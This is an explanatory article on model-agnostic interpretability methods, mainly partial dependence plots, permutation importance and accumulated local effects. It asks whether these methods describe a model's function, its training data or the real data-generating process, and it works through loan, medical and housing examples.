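# Partial dependence plots, surrogate models and other model-agnostic explanations: do they describe the model or its training data?

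## What an explanation of a black-box model can be about

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that uses past cases with known outcomes to build programs that predict outcomes. For example, a bank may have records of several thousand loans, each listing facts about the borrower (income, existing debt, number of open accounts) and whether the borrower defaulted. The facts are the *features*, the default is the *outcome*, and the records together are the *training data*. A learning algorithm searches a family of functions for one whose predictions are close to the recorded outcomes. In the standard formal account, which Watson (2022) sets out in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, the records are independent draws from an unknown probability distribution, a loss function measures the distance between prediction and outcome, and the algorithm selects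 the function with the smallest loss.

Training produces a *model function* f, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, including applicants unlike anyone in the bank's files. If f is a weighted sum of three features, a person can read the weights. But Christoph Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that a neural network may need millions of multiplications for a single prediction, more than any person can follow.

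Model-agnostic explanation methods avoid this problem by using only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued for treating models as black-box functions because it leaves people free to choose the model and the form of explanation separately. As Seldon's *Introduction* to its Alibi explanation software points out, "black box" here means only that the explanation method needs no access to the model's workings, although people usually use the term for a model whose workings are too complicated to understand. Even a one-line formula is a black box in this sense if the analyst only queries it. A model-agnostic method can still give different results for different models, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) tested the expectation that the results would be the same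 and found it false.

Molnar breaks the procedure into four steps: sample data, intervene on it, get the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate them. At the bank, an analyst might take 1,000 past applicants, set everyone's debt to 10,000 euros without changing the other features, run the altered applications through the model and average the outputs. Repeating this for other amounts of debt gives the points of a partial dependence plot. The plot is a global explanation because it summarises the model's behaviour over many inputs. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the rejection of one applicant.

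The analyst computes that average by taking applicants from the bank's records, overwriting one of their features, and averaging the model's outputs for them, so it is not obvious what the number describes.

### Four things to explain

An explanation could describe the model's *internal computation*, meaning the steps, weights and intermediate quantities that turn an input into an output. It could describe the model function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the steps that produce it. It could describe the training examples, which here are the particular loans in the bank's files. Or it could describe the *data-generating process*, the real-world process that produced the examples. For the bank, this is how people in its area earn, borrow and repay, or fail to repay.

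The same statement can be true of some of these and false of others. Suppose the bank's model uses income and debt but ignores the number of open accounts, and that borrowers with many accounts tend to carry more debt and so default more often. The statement "the number of open accounts matters for default" is true of the training examples, in which borrowers with nine accounts defaulted more often than borrowers with two. It is also true of the data-generating process if the same pattern holds in the population the bank draws its customers from. But it is false of the model function, because changing an applicant's accounts from nine to two while keeping income and debt the same doesn't change the output. A rejected applicant who closes seven accounts but has the same income and debt will be rejected again.

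Other combinations are also possible. Suppose the bank also records age, and its files contain only twelve borrowers over seventy, five of whom happened to default. If a flexible model has picked this up, "Applicants over seventy are a high risk" is true of the examples and of the model function, but may be wrong about older people in the area. A program could also add the number of accounts in one step and subtract it in a later one, so that the number is used in the internal computation but has no effect on the model function.

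A true statement about the data-generating process need not be a statement about causes. Watson recounts a well-known model that predicted deaths among pneumonia patients and assigned a low risk to patients with asthma. Doctors knew that asthmatics were in danger and sent them quickly to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. The model was therefore right that asthmatics died less often in a process that included this treatment, but it would have been wrong to conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have endangered asthmatics by delaying their care.

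Researchers classify explanations in different ways. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) separates behavioural methods, which relate inputs to outputs, from mechanistic ones, which look for the internal structures that drive the behaviour. Molnar lists the influence of single training examples on a prediction as a separate question with its own techniques. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) reports an ongoing debate about whether explanations should describe the data-generating process as well as the model.

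Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a reason why someone interested in the world might skip a model's internal computation. They predicted the mathematics grades of pupils in Portuguese schools, first with a linear model that used only the grade in Portuguese. Its slope of 0.77 measures the strength of the association between the two grades. A three-layer neural network with all the available features cut the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights can't be interpreted this way, because a large weight in the first layer may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such a model represents the world only as a whole, through the function it computes. A single weight can be essential to how the network works without corresponding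 to anything about the pupils or their schools.

### Explanations as statistics of a function

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, offer a definition broad enough to cover most explanations of trained models. A statistic in the ordinary sense boils a complicated object down to something small, as the mean turns a whole distribution of incomes into one number. Bordt and colleagues define a statistic of a function in the same spirit, as a mapping

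F(f, 𝒟, x) → a list of k numbers,

where f is a function of d features, 𝒟 is a probability distribution over those features and x is one particular input. Some statistics ignore some of the arguments. The slope of f at x needs no distribution, and the average output over all applicants needs no particular x. Shapley values, which divide one prediction into shares credited to the features, use all three.

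The definition is broad enough to include a model's error rate on new cases and measures of fairness, which few people would call explanations. Bordt and colleagues accept this. They say a statistic that fits the definition explains something only if it has an *interpretation*, meaning that it formalises an intuitive question and the link between the question and the formula is clear. They think that many popular methods fail this test. Several methods are meant to measure which features are "important" for a prediction, but they return very different numbers, so they cannot all formalise the same idea.

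The first argument of F is a function, so two programs that compute the same f by different steps get the same value of F. Explanations of this form therefore cannot be used to distinguish them. Bordt and colleagues add in a footnote that some methods for neural networks depend on how the network's parameters represent the function. For those methods, the definition has to use the space of parameters instead of the space of functions.

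Data enter the formula twice. If T is the training data and I is the learning algorithm, then f = I(T) and the explanation is F(I(T), 𝒟, x). The training data shape f, and 𝒟 is the distribution over which the method averages. In practice, an analyst replaces 𝒟 with a finite set of *background data*, often the training inputs again, which makes it easy to forget that those inputs are used in two ways.

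The average output of a model can change with the background data even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 5% for every applicant with a job and 15% for every applicant without one. Its average output is 6% over background data in which one applicant in ten is unemployed, and 10% over background data in which half are. If the bank instead retrains the model on new loans and keeps the background data fixed, any change in the average comes from the model. An analyst who updates both at once, as happens when the same table is used for training and as background data, cannot tell which one changed the average. Seldon's explanations, according to its documentation, depend on the model, the data and, for local methods, the instance, and the insight they give into the data is indirect.

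### Four models that agree on every data point

We can compare methods on a very small example. A feature X1 takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and a second feature X2 and the outcome Y always equal X1. For instance, X1 could be the income that a loan applicant states (low, middle or high) and X2 the income on the applicant's tax record, in a town where nobody misstates their income. The table gives the outputs of four models, first for the three inputs that occur and then for three that never do.

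| Input (x1, x2) | Occurs in the data? | Model A: x1 | Model B: x2 | Model C: (x1 + x2)/2 | Model D: 11x1 − 10x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 11 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −10 |
| (1, −1) | no | 1 | −1 | 0 | 21 |

All four models have the form x2 + w(x1 − x2), with w equal to 1 for A, 0 for B, ½ for C and 11 for D. In the data x1 − x2 is always zero, so w has no effect and every prediction is perfect. When x1 and x2 differ, models with different values of w give different outputs. Such inputs, which the data-generating process rarely or never produces, are called *off-data inputs*. More data would not help to choose between the models, since every new applicant would also have x1 = x2.

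Exact copies are rare in real data, but near-duplicate features are common. Models that make correct predictions for different reasons are a practical problem. In the textbook's *Introduction*, Molnar mentions a classifier of wolves and dogs that relied on snow in the background of the pictures, a flaw that did not lower its score on the test set. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports that SHAP, the common software for Shapley values, gave different explanations for equally accurate models of credit data.

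A correct explanation of the data-generating process should be the same for all four models, because there is only one process. X1 and X2 carry the same information, either of them predicts Y perfectly, and nothing in the distribution favours one over the other. If the explanation is about the model function instead, it should differ for each model. A ignores x2, B ignores x1, C weights them equally, and D magnifies a small difference between them. An explanation could also be about the internal computation, which the formulas do not determine, since a program for model A might well add x1 and x2 and then subtract x2.

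The example can be used to test explanation methods. If a method returns the same result for all four models, its result does not reflect any of the differences between their functions. A model-agnostic method can return different results only if it queries inputs with x1 ≠ x2, because the models are indistinguishable on the data.

### Two senses of an accurate explanation

People who call an explanation accurate may mean that it has *fidelity*, meaning it closely reproduces the model's outputs, or that it is correct about the world. "Raise x1 by one, leave x2 alone, and the output rises by 11" has perfect fidelity to model D, but it is useless as a description of the town, where stated income never changes without the tax record. The statement "x1 predicts Y perfectly" is correct about the town, but it doesn't explain model B, which never uses x1.

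*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between the accuracy of an explanation and the accuracy of the decision it explains. A bank can refuse a loan wrongly and still explain the refusal accurately. Under the report's principle of explanation accuracy, an explanation can be accurate about the reason for an output or about the system's process. Queries alone can establish much less about the process than about the reason for an output.

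An explanation can describe an accurate model faithfully and still be wrong about the world. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, identify two sources of error. The model may approximate the relationships in the data badly (low predictive accuracy), and the explanation may describe badly what the model has learned (low descriptive accuracy). They advise maximising both kinds of accuracy. Model D has both, since its predictions are perfect and the sentence about the rise of 11 describes it exactly, yet the sentence holds for nobody in the town. This can happen because predictive accuracy tests the model only where there are data, while the explanation may be about its behaviour elsewhere. As a partial safeguard, Murdoch and colleagues also tell analysts not to interpret any part of a model that changes under small, reasonable changes to the model or the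 data, which would probably rule out interpreting the weight of 11.

Which sense of accuracy someone needs depends on what they want to know. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast a rejected loan applicant with a biologist looking for the genes behind a response to a cancer drug. The applicant needs to know how this bank's model works, while the biologist has no interest in the particular model that was fitted. Freiesleben and colleagues call the two activities model audit and scientific inference. An auditor may have good reason to care about off-data inputs, such as those from an applicant who lies about income. Model D would give that applicant a score of 21. Watson holds that much of the disagreement over the right method goes away once people say whether they mean the model or the system behind it.

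Chen and colleagues use "true to the data" both for explanations that reflect correlations in the data and for explanations that reveal the natural mechanism. With a large and representative sample, the correlations at least will be close to those in the population. If a bank's records include only twelve borrowers over seventy, the correlations for that group may not be, and an explanation can then be true to the records but wrong about the people the bank lends to.

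## Partial dependence plots: averages of the model's outputs

When the bank analyst sets every applicant's debt to 10,000 euros and averages the model's outputs, she computes one point of a partial dependence plot (PDP). Friedman (2001) introduced these plots in *Greedy Function Approximation*, alongside gradient boosting, a learning algorithm that adds up many small decision trees. A function of ten features can't be drawn directly, so Friedman plotted its average against one or two features at a time.

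For a model function f and a feature j, the partial dependence function is

PD_j(x) = E[f(x, X_−j)],

where x is a value of feature j, X_−j stands for all the other features, and E is the average over the distribution that those other features have in the whole population. The distribution stays the same whatever x is. High incomes get the same weight when the analyst sets debt to 50,000 euros as when she sets it to zero, even if people with large debts tend to earn more. Statisticians call this *marginal averaging*. In plain words, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) puts it to clinical researchers, a PDP answers the question of what the model would predict on average if everyone had this value of the feature.

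The analyst estimates this average from n rows of background data:

estimated PD_j(x) = (1/n) × [f(x, row 1's other features) + … + f(x, row n's other features)].

The computation has four steps.

1. Choose a grid of values for feature j, such as debts of 0, 5,000 and 10,000 euros and so on.
2. Write one grid value into feature j of every background row and leave the other features as they are.
3. Run the altered rows through the model and average the outputs.
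4. Do the same for every other grid value and join the averages with a line.

Model D from the earlier example, f = 11x1 − 10x2, is simple enough that we can compute its partial dependence by hand. The background data are the three kinds of applicant in the town.

| Background applicant (x1, x2) | Output with X1 set to −1 | Output with X1 set to 0 | Output with X1 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 10 | 21 |
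| (0, 0) | −11 | 0 | 11 |
| (1, 1) | −21 | −10 | 1 |
| Average (the PDP) | −11 | 0 | 11 |

The average rises by 11 for each step in X1, although six of the nine inputs behind it never occur in the town.

Plotting one applicant's row of this table gives an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve, which shows the model's output for that applicant as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The PDP is the average of these curves. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing all the curves together.

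Model D's three curves are parallel because the model is *additive* in X1: its output is the sum of a part that depends only on X1 and a part that depends only on the other features. Curves with different shapes indicate an *interaction*, where the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. The PDP alone cannot be used to detect interactions. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose steeply with a feature X2 if a third feature was positive and fell just as steeply if it was negative. They fitted a boosted-tree model, and its PDP for X2 was nearly flat because the upward and downward effects cancelled out. The ICE curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling.

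The same thing happened when Goldstein and colleagues used data from a trial in which 156 people with depression had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They trained a model to predict how depressed each person would be after 15 weeks. The PDP for the treatment was flat, but the individual curves ranged from three points better to three points worse on a standard scale of depression, a span of almost a fifth of the range observed in the trial. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones. A doctor who saw only the PDP would have concluded that the choice of treatment made no difference to the predictions.

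### What enters the calculation

A PDP depends only on the model function and the background inputs. The bank's analyst could delete the column that records who defaulted and still get the same plot. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, point out that the rows used for such an explanation need not be the training data or include outcomes.

The outcomes shaped f during training, but the PDP calculation never compares f with them. Suppose the town changes so that Y now equals −X1, while the applicants' stated incomes and tax records stay the same. All four models are now wrong for two thirds of the applicants, but their plots are unchanged. A PDP therefore can't show by itself whether the model is right, so someone has to check the predictions against outcomes.

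Goldstein and colleagues used the outcomes to test whether the interaction in the depression model existed outside the model. They fitted an additive model, in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, and generated 19 artificial sets of outcomes by adding its shuffled errors to its predictions. They then retrained the original algorithm on each set and hid the real ICE plot among the 19 artificial ones. The real plot stood out clearly, and a viewer would pick it by luck only one time in twenty. They ran the same test on a neural network that predicted white wine quality and whose curves for acidity also had different shapes. The real plot was easy to confuse with an artificial one, so the evidence for an interaction in the wines themselves was weak.

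Analysts disagree about whether the background rows should be the training inputs or held-out data. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, show that held-out data are preferable in theory, because the model depends on its training rows and an average over those same rows may be biased. In their simulations this bias was negligible and mattered less than the number of rows, which is usually larger for the training data. The variance due to having only n rows is proportional to 1/n and also depends on how much the ICE curves differ from each other. If the analyst shifts the curves to a common level and the feature has no interactions in the model, this variance is zero, because every row gives the same curve.

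Sometimes the software determines the background data. Friedman described a shortcut for decision trees, which sort applicants using a series of questions, each about one feature. To compute the PDP for debt, the program follows the matching branch at every question about debt. At every other question it follows both branches, weighting each by the fraction of training applicants who took it. *Partial dependence plots*, in an older version of scikit-learn's documentation, warns that this method always averages over the training data. An analyst who supplies different rows changes only the grid.

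The shortcut can also give a different curve from the four-step procedure. If a tree splits applicants by debt first and then by income, the fractions stored at the income split come only from applicants on one side of the debt split. When debt and income are related, those fractions differ from the ones for all applicants.

### Four models, four pairs of plots

All four models in the example have the form x2 + w(x1 − x2), so the PDP for X1 is w·x1 plus (1 − w) times the mean of X2. That mean is zero in the town, so the PDP is a line with slope w. The slopes for X1 and X2 are 1 and 0 for model A, 0 and 1 for B, 0.5 and 0.5 for C, and 11 and −10 for D. A model's w can therefore be read from its pair of PDPs, but not from the town's data. The plots describe the four functions correctly, but the slopes differ between models, so they can't be facts about the town.

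Friedman also considered *conditional averaging*, which uses only the applicants whose X1 equals x1. In the town, those applicants' X2 also equals x1, so the average output is x1 and the curve has a slope of 1 for every model, even model B, which never uses X1. Friedman preferred the marginal average because the conditional one mixes the model's dependence on a feature with dependence that comes only from the feature's association with others.

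### How the background data change the curve

For an additive model, f = g(x_j) + h(other features), the partial dependence function is g(x) plus the average of h. The background data affect only that average, so they shift the curve up or down without changing its shape. If the mean of X2 were 3 instead of 0, model D's curve for X1 would be 11x1 − 30, with the same slope as before.

One of Friedman's own applications was of this kind. He modelled the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area from their answers to 13 other questions in a survey, and found that an additive model was accurate enough. The model's partial dependence curve for age rose to the 45–54 bracket and then fell. Because the model was additive, other background data would have given the same rise and fall.

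Things are different when features interact. Suppose a broker's model predicts each client's gain for the day as f = x1·x2, where x1 is the change in a share's price and x2 is the number of shares the client holds. A negative x2 means that the client has sold borrowed shares and gains when the price falls. The PDP for the price change is

PD_1(x) = x · (mean of X2),

a straight line whose slope is the average holding. If the clients hold two shares on average, the slope is 2. At a second broker, where the average holding is −1, the same model has a slope of −1, and an analyst who saw both plots might well think that the brokers used different models. If the positive and negative holdings cancel, the plot is flat, although a price change alters the predicted gain of every client with a holding. If price changes also average zero, the plot for X2 is flat as well, and the two plots together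 suggest that the model uses neither feature. The ICE curves for x1 would show what is going on, since each is a line with the client's own holding as its slope.

When a model is a product, f = g(x_j) · h(other features), the PDP for feature j is g(x_j) times the average of h. A negative average therefore turns the curve of g upside down, and an average of zero makes the plot flat. Friedman wrote that the partial dependence function completely describes how the output of such a model varies with feature j, but the broker's model shows that this claim needs a qualification.

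A milder version appears in Friedman's data on 13,317 garnets, where the model predicted titanium concentration from the concentrations of other elements. Its output hardly depended on gallium when there was very little zirconium, and depended on it more as zirconium increased. The slope of the gallium curve therefore depends partly on how much zirconium the background garnets contain, and the curve would be nearly flat if they contained almost none.

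### Effects on the model's output

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* tells clinical researchers not to use PDPs for causal questions, because a PDP shows association rather than causation. This is good advice for someone about to change a patient's treatment, but "association" isn't quite the right word. In the town, the association between stated income and the outcome has a slope of 1, while model D's PDP has a slope of 11. The plot is causal in a narrow sense, because it shows how much the model's output changes on average when someone changes one input and leaves the others alone.

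Loftus and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. In causal inference, the *natural direct effect* of a variable is the effect it has when everything it would normally influence stays at its original value. To find a feature's natural direct effect on the model's output, one changes that feature and keeps all the others at their original values, which produces exactly the altered rows of the PDP procedure. The ICE curves are therefore the natural direct effects for individual rows, and the PDP is their average. The theorem holds for any model and any causal relations among the features. Loftus and colleagues add that it applies to the model's output and not necessarily to the real outcome.

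A direct effect can have the opposite sign from the total effect. Their example uses parental income P, school funding F and the starting salary S of a school's graduates, all in arbitrary units. P lies between 0 and 1.5, F is 2P³ plus noise, and S is F − P² plus noise. Suppose a model has learned the equation for S perfectly. Its PDP for parental income is a constant minus P², which falls by 2.25 as P rises from 0 to 1.5. But if parental income actually rose by that much, funding would rise by 6.75 and salaries by 4.5. The PDP correctly shows the effect of income with funding held fixed, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know what would happen if parents earned more.

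To answer that question, Loftus and colleagues propose plots in which the other features change in response to the one being varied. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features and uses it to work out these changes for each row. They tried this on measurements of signalling proteins in human cells. As the level of one protein, PKA, increased, the predicted level of another decreased in the PDP but increased in their plot. Their simulations show that such a plot can mislead if the causal model is wrong.

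Holding the other features fixed can even be impossible. If a model's inputs include a country's population, GDP and GDP per person, one of them can't change while the other two stay the same. The model will still return a prediction for the altered row, and the PDP will include it in the average.

### Effects on the real outcome

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that Friedman's formula is the same as one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Pearl's *back-door adjustment* is

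E[Y | do(X_j = x)] = average over X_−j of E[Y | X_j = x, X_−j].

do(X_j = x) means that someone sets the feature to x, as in an experiment, instead of observing that it equals x. If the model function equals the true average outcome for each combination of features, the right-hand side is the PDP. The plot then shows the feature's effect on the real outcome, provided that the other features meet Pearl's *back-door criterion*. The criterion requires that none of them is a consequence of feature j, and that together they block every path that connects feature j to the outcome through a cause of feature j.

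As the four models show, a model can fail the accuracy requirement even when all its predictions are right. Their PDPs for stated income have four different slopes, at most one of which can be its effect on the outcome. The formula requires the model to be right on every combination in the average, including those that never occur. PDPs of real models also differ, though less. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model to predict the fuel economy of 398 types of car. The PDPs all showed a small effect of acceleration, but its direction differed between them.

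The ban on consequences rules out the PDP for parental income, because school funding depends on parental income. Zhao and Hastie found a similar case in house prices from 506 areas of Boston. In the raw data, prices were higher further from the centres of employment, but a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted lower prices further out when the other features were held fixed. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people pay more to live near the centre, but that areas near it may have more crime, which lowers prices. The PDP left out this part of the effect of location because the crime rate was one of the fixed features.

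An analyst who wants a feature's total effect can leave that feature's consequences out of the model. In the school example, an accurate model trained on parental income alone would learn 2P³ − P², and its curve would show the total effect. But which features count as consequences depends on the feature being plotted. Parental income causes school funding, not the reverse, so the full model's PDP for funding does show its total effect, a slope of 1. The same model's PDP for income shows only a direct effect, and the plots don't indicate this difference.

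The requirement about paths usually fails because a common cause is missing from the data. Suppose illness makes people borrow more and default more, but the bank doesn't record illness. An accurate model will predict more defaults at higher debts partly because people with those debts are more often ill. The PDP for debt will then overstate how much lending someone more money would raise their risk of default. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* states the general rule that an analyst must adjust for any common causes of the feature and the outcome.

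Adding features does not always help. Suppose careless spending raises people's debts, illness makes them default, and both make people likely to see a debt counsellor. The bank records only debt and visits to a counsellor. Carelessness and illness may be unrelated among applicants in general, but among those who have seen a counsellor, careful spenders are more likely to be ill, since carelessness did not bring them there. In that group, people with low debt are therefore more likely to be ill, and illness makes people default, so a model that uses the visits will make debt look less harmful than it is. Pearl calls a variable with two causes, like the visits, a *collider*. The bank would get a better estimate of the effect of debt by leaving the visits out of the model.

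The bank can't establish from its records alone that the criterion holds, because the criterion concerns causes that may not be recorded. Zhao and Hastie say they relied on judgement for the causal assumptions in their own examples. For air pollution in Boston, they assumed that pollution doesn't cause any of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. On these assumptions, the PDPs of three models suggested that pollution had little effect on house prices until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 on the data set's scale, where prices dropped sharply. They could not tell whether the drop was caused by pollution or by some unrecorded difference between the areas. Zhao and Hastie therefore recommend using PDPs to suggest causal hypotheses, and testing these with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

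## Correlated features: explanations that rest on inputs the model never saw

When the analyst computed model D's partial dependence on stated income, six of the nine inputs in her average described applicants who don't exist in the town. Something similar happens whenever features are correlated, because overwriting one feature and keeping the rest breaks the relation between them. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. To measure the effect of pregnancy status, the usual methods evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

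The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) plotted 200 points scattered closely around the line x2 = x1. All the points with x1 near 0.3 also have x2 near 0.3. But the PDP at x1 = 0.3 averages the model's outputs over the full range of x2, and most of those inputs are in regions with no data.

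A model returns an output for such an input, but its training did little to determine that output. The learning algorithm chose f because its outputs were close to the recorded outcomes at the training inputs, so bad outputs where there were no training inputs didn't count against it. What f does there depends on the kind of model. A linear model continues its straight line, a decision tree reuses an average of outcomes recorded at other inputs, and a neural network computes whatever its weights imply. This is *extrapolation*, and it is why the town's data can't rule out model D.

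### Permutation importance

Partial dependence plots share this defect with *permutation importance*, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests. It measures how much worse a model predicts when someone scrambles one of its features. The analyst computes the model's average loss on her data, shuffles the column for feature j so that each applicant gets a randomly chosen applicant's value, and computes the loss again:

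importance of j = (average loss with column j shuffled) − (average loss with the data as they are).

This number depends on the recorded outcomes because the loss compares predictions with them, whereas a PDP does not use outcomes. But the shuffled rows are just as artificial as the rows used to compute a PDP. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* is a good recent example of the problem.

 

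That 2026 work ranks features of the light flashes that telescopes record. One feature, density, is calculated from a flash's brightness, width and length, so shuffling density alone produces flashes whose density doesn't match those three measurements.

In the town, two thirds of the shuffled rows are off-data inputs. With squared error as the loss, the importance of X1 is 4/3 · w² and that of X2 is 4/3 · (1 − w)². For model C both are 1/3, although the bank could delete either column, retrain and predict just as well. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes the general point that the importance of a redundant feature need not vanish as its correlation with another approaches 1. For model D the two values are about 161 and 133, whereas always predicting zero would give a squared error of only 2/3.

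### Why flexible models overrate correlated features

Several earlier studies had found that permutation importance favours correlated features. Hooker and Mentch set out to explain why, using data from a formula they had chosen themselves:

The outcome is Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 + X5 + 0·X6 + 0.5·X7 + 0.8·X8 + 1.2·X9 + 1.5·X10 + ε, where ε is a little noise.

Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 observations, fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network, ranked the features by permutation importance, and repeated this 50 times. In one version all the features were independent, and in the other X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.9. Every feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the sizes of the true coefficients give the right ranking. X1 to X5 should tie, behind X9 and X10.

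With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. With correlated features, the linear models still did, but the random forests and neural networks ranked X1 and X2 above X3, X4 and X5, and often above X9. The linear models had an advantage because the true formula was linear, so they could extrapolate correctly into regions without data. In a variant where X1 and X2 had coefficients of only 0.8, more data eliminated the overrating of these two features when the correlation was weak, but even 5,000 observations only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

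A simpler process shows how a forest goes wrong. Its two features have a correlation of 0.9, the outcome is X1 plus noise, and X2 has no effect. Each tree in the forest divides the input space into rectangles and predicts, for any input, the average outcome of the training points in the same rectangle. Hardly any training points lie in the corner where x1 is large and x2 is small, so a rectangle that covers this corner has to include points from elsewhere. It may extend along x2 to points where both features are large, or along x1 to points where both are small.

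The forest predicts about 0.9 for a point with x1 = x2 = 0.9. Shuffling X2 might turn this point into (0.9, 0.1). The right prediction is still 0.9, and trees whose rectangles extend upwards will give roughly that, but trees whose rectangles extend sideways will predict something like 0.1. If half the trees are of each kind, the forest predicts 0.5, its error rises, and X2 is scored as important. That score correctly describes the forest, whose output in that corner depends on x2, but X2 has no such influence in the process that generated the data.

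Neural networks make less systematic errors. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data from the same process, the networks' outputs varied much more in the corners of the feature space that held no data than near the data. These fluctuations also raise the error after shuffling, which makes the shuffled feature look more important.

### Restricted permutations

An obvious remedy is to shuffle only in ways that keep the rows realistic. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, do this in four steps:

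1. Replace each value of each feature by a normal score, the value that has the same rank in a standard bell curve.
2. Use a regression to predict feature j's scores from the other features' scores, and record how far each row is from its prediction.
3. Shuffle these leftovers among the rows and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the new scores back to the feature's original scale.

An applicant with large debts might then get a different income that is still plausible for someone with such debts. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a *Gaussian copula*, meaning that their normal scores follow a multivariate normal distribution. Real features may not meet this condition.

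They tried the method on Hooker and Mentch's formula, again with 2,000 observations, three kinds of model and 50 repetitions. On new data, the linear model and the neural network explained about 99% of the variance in the outcome, and the random forest explained 85%. With ordinary shuffling, the forest again exaggerated the importance of X1 and X2. The neural network gave them about the same importance as when the features were independent, presumably because it had learned the formula well enough to extrapolate. With restricted shuffling, the results for the linear model and the network were close to the values that Borgonovo and colleagues count as correct, while the forest's results varied more.

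Hooker and Mentch had different correct values in mind. When the features are independent, X1 and X3 both have a true importance of 0.1667. With the correlation, X3 stays at about that level but X1 falls to 0.0332, although its coefficient is still 1. Restricting the permutations removes the extrapolation, but it also changes what importance measures, because restricted importance counts only the information that a feature adds to the others. X2 already supplies most of X1's information, so by this standard the linear model's ordinary importance for X1 is five times too high, even though the model extrapolates correctly.

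Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, show that in a linear model this kind of importance shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%, close to the drop in the test. They consider this as serious a fault as extrapolation, because a feature with a small coefficient can rank above two correlated features that both affect the output far more. In the town, stated income predicts the tax record exactly, so nothing is left over to shuffle and both features get an importance of zero in all four models. A reader could easily conclude that the models use neither feature, when the zeros mean only that neither adds anything to the other.

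Hooker and Mentch's recommended remedies also shrink the measured importance of correlated features. One is to shuffle a feature, train a new model on the shuffled data and compare the errors. In a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant under this method. The second result measures how well the learning algorithm can do without temperature, so the original forest may still rely on it heavily.

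Ordinary and restricted shuffling gave very different importances on the Boston house prices. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. It explained about 92% of the variance in the test data, more than their neural network or random forest. Ordinary shuffling gave the feature for land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. Restricted shuffling gave it 0.72. The importance of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65. They also examined the queries behind the SHAP explanation for a house worth 8.8 thousand dollars, and found that the model had priced one altered version of it at −1,000.

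The random forest, which did worst in the simulation, was hardly affected. A forest can only return averages of outcomes in its training data, so it never predicts a price of −1,000. A formula with products in it has no such limit, and that model, the most accurate of the three on real houses, was the least reliable on impossible ones. The size of the correction also depends on how one generates realistic values. Another method in the same paper, which uses synthetic copies of the features, called knockoffs, left the importance of the zoning feature at 54.

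### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed *accumulated local effects* (ALE) plots as a replacement for PDPs. They keep the queries close to the data by changing a feature only slightly. To draw one for debt, the analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the observed range of debt into narrow intervals that contain about the same number of applicants. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses 20.
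2. For each applicant in an interval, get the model's output with debt at the top of the interval and at the bottom, leave the other features alone, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to each point on the axis, and shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

Before the final shift, the height of the curve at x is

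ALE_j(x) = sum over intervals k up to x of the average of [f(z_k, other features) − f(z_k−1, other features)],

where z_k−1 and z_k are the ends of interval k and the average covers the applicants whose debt lies in it.

Conditional averaging also stays close to the data, but it mixes the effects of related features. ALE compares each applicant only with a slightly altered copy, so whatever a related feature such as income adds to the output cancels out.

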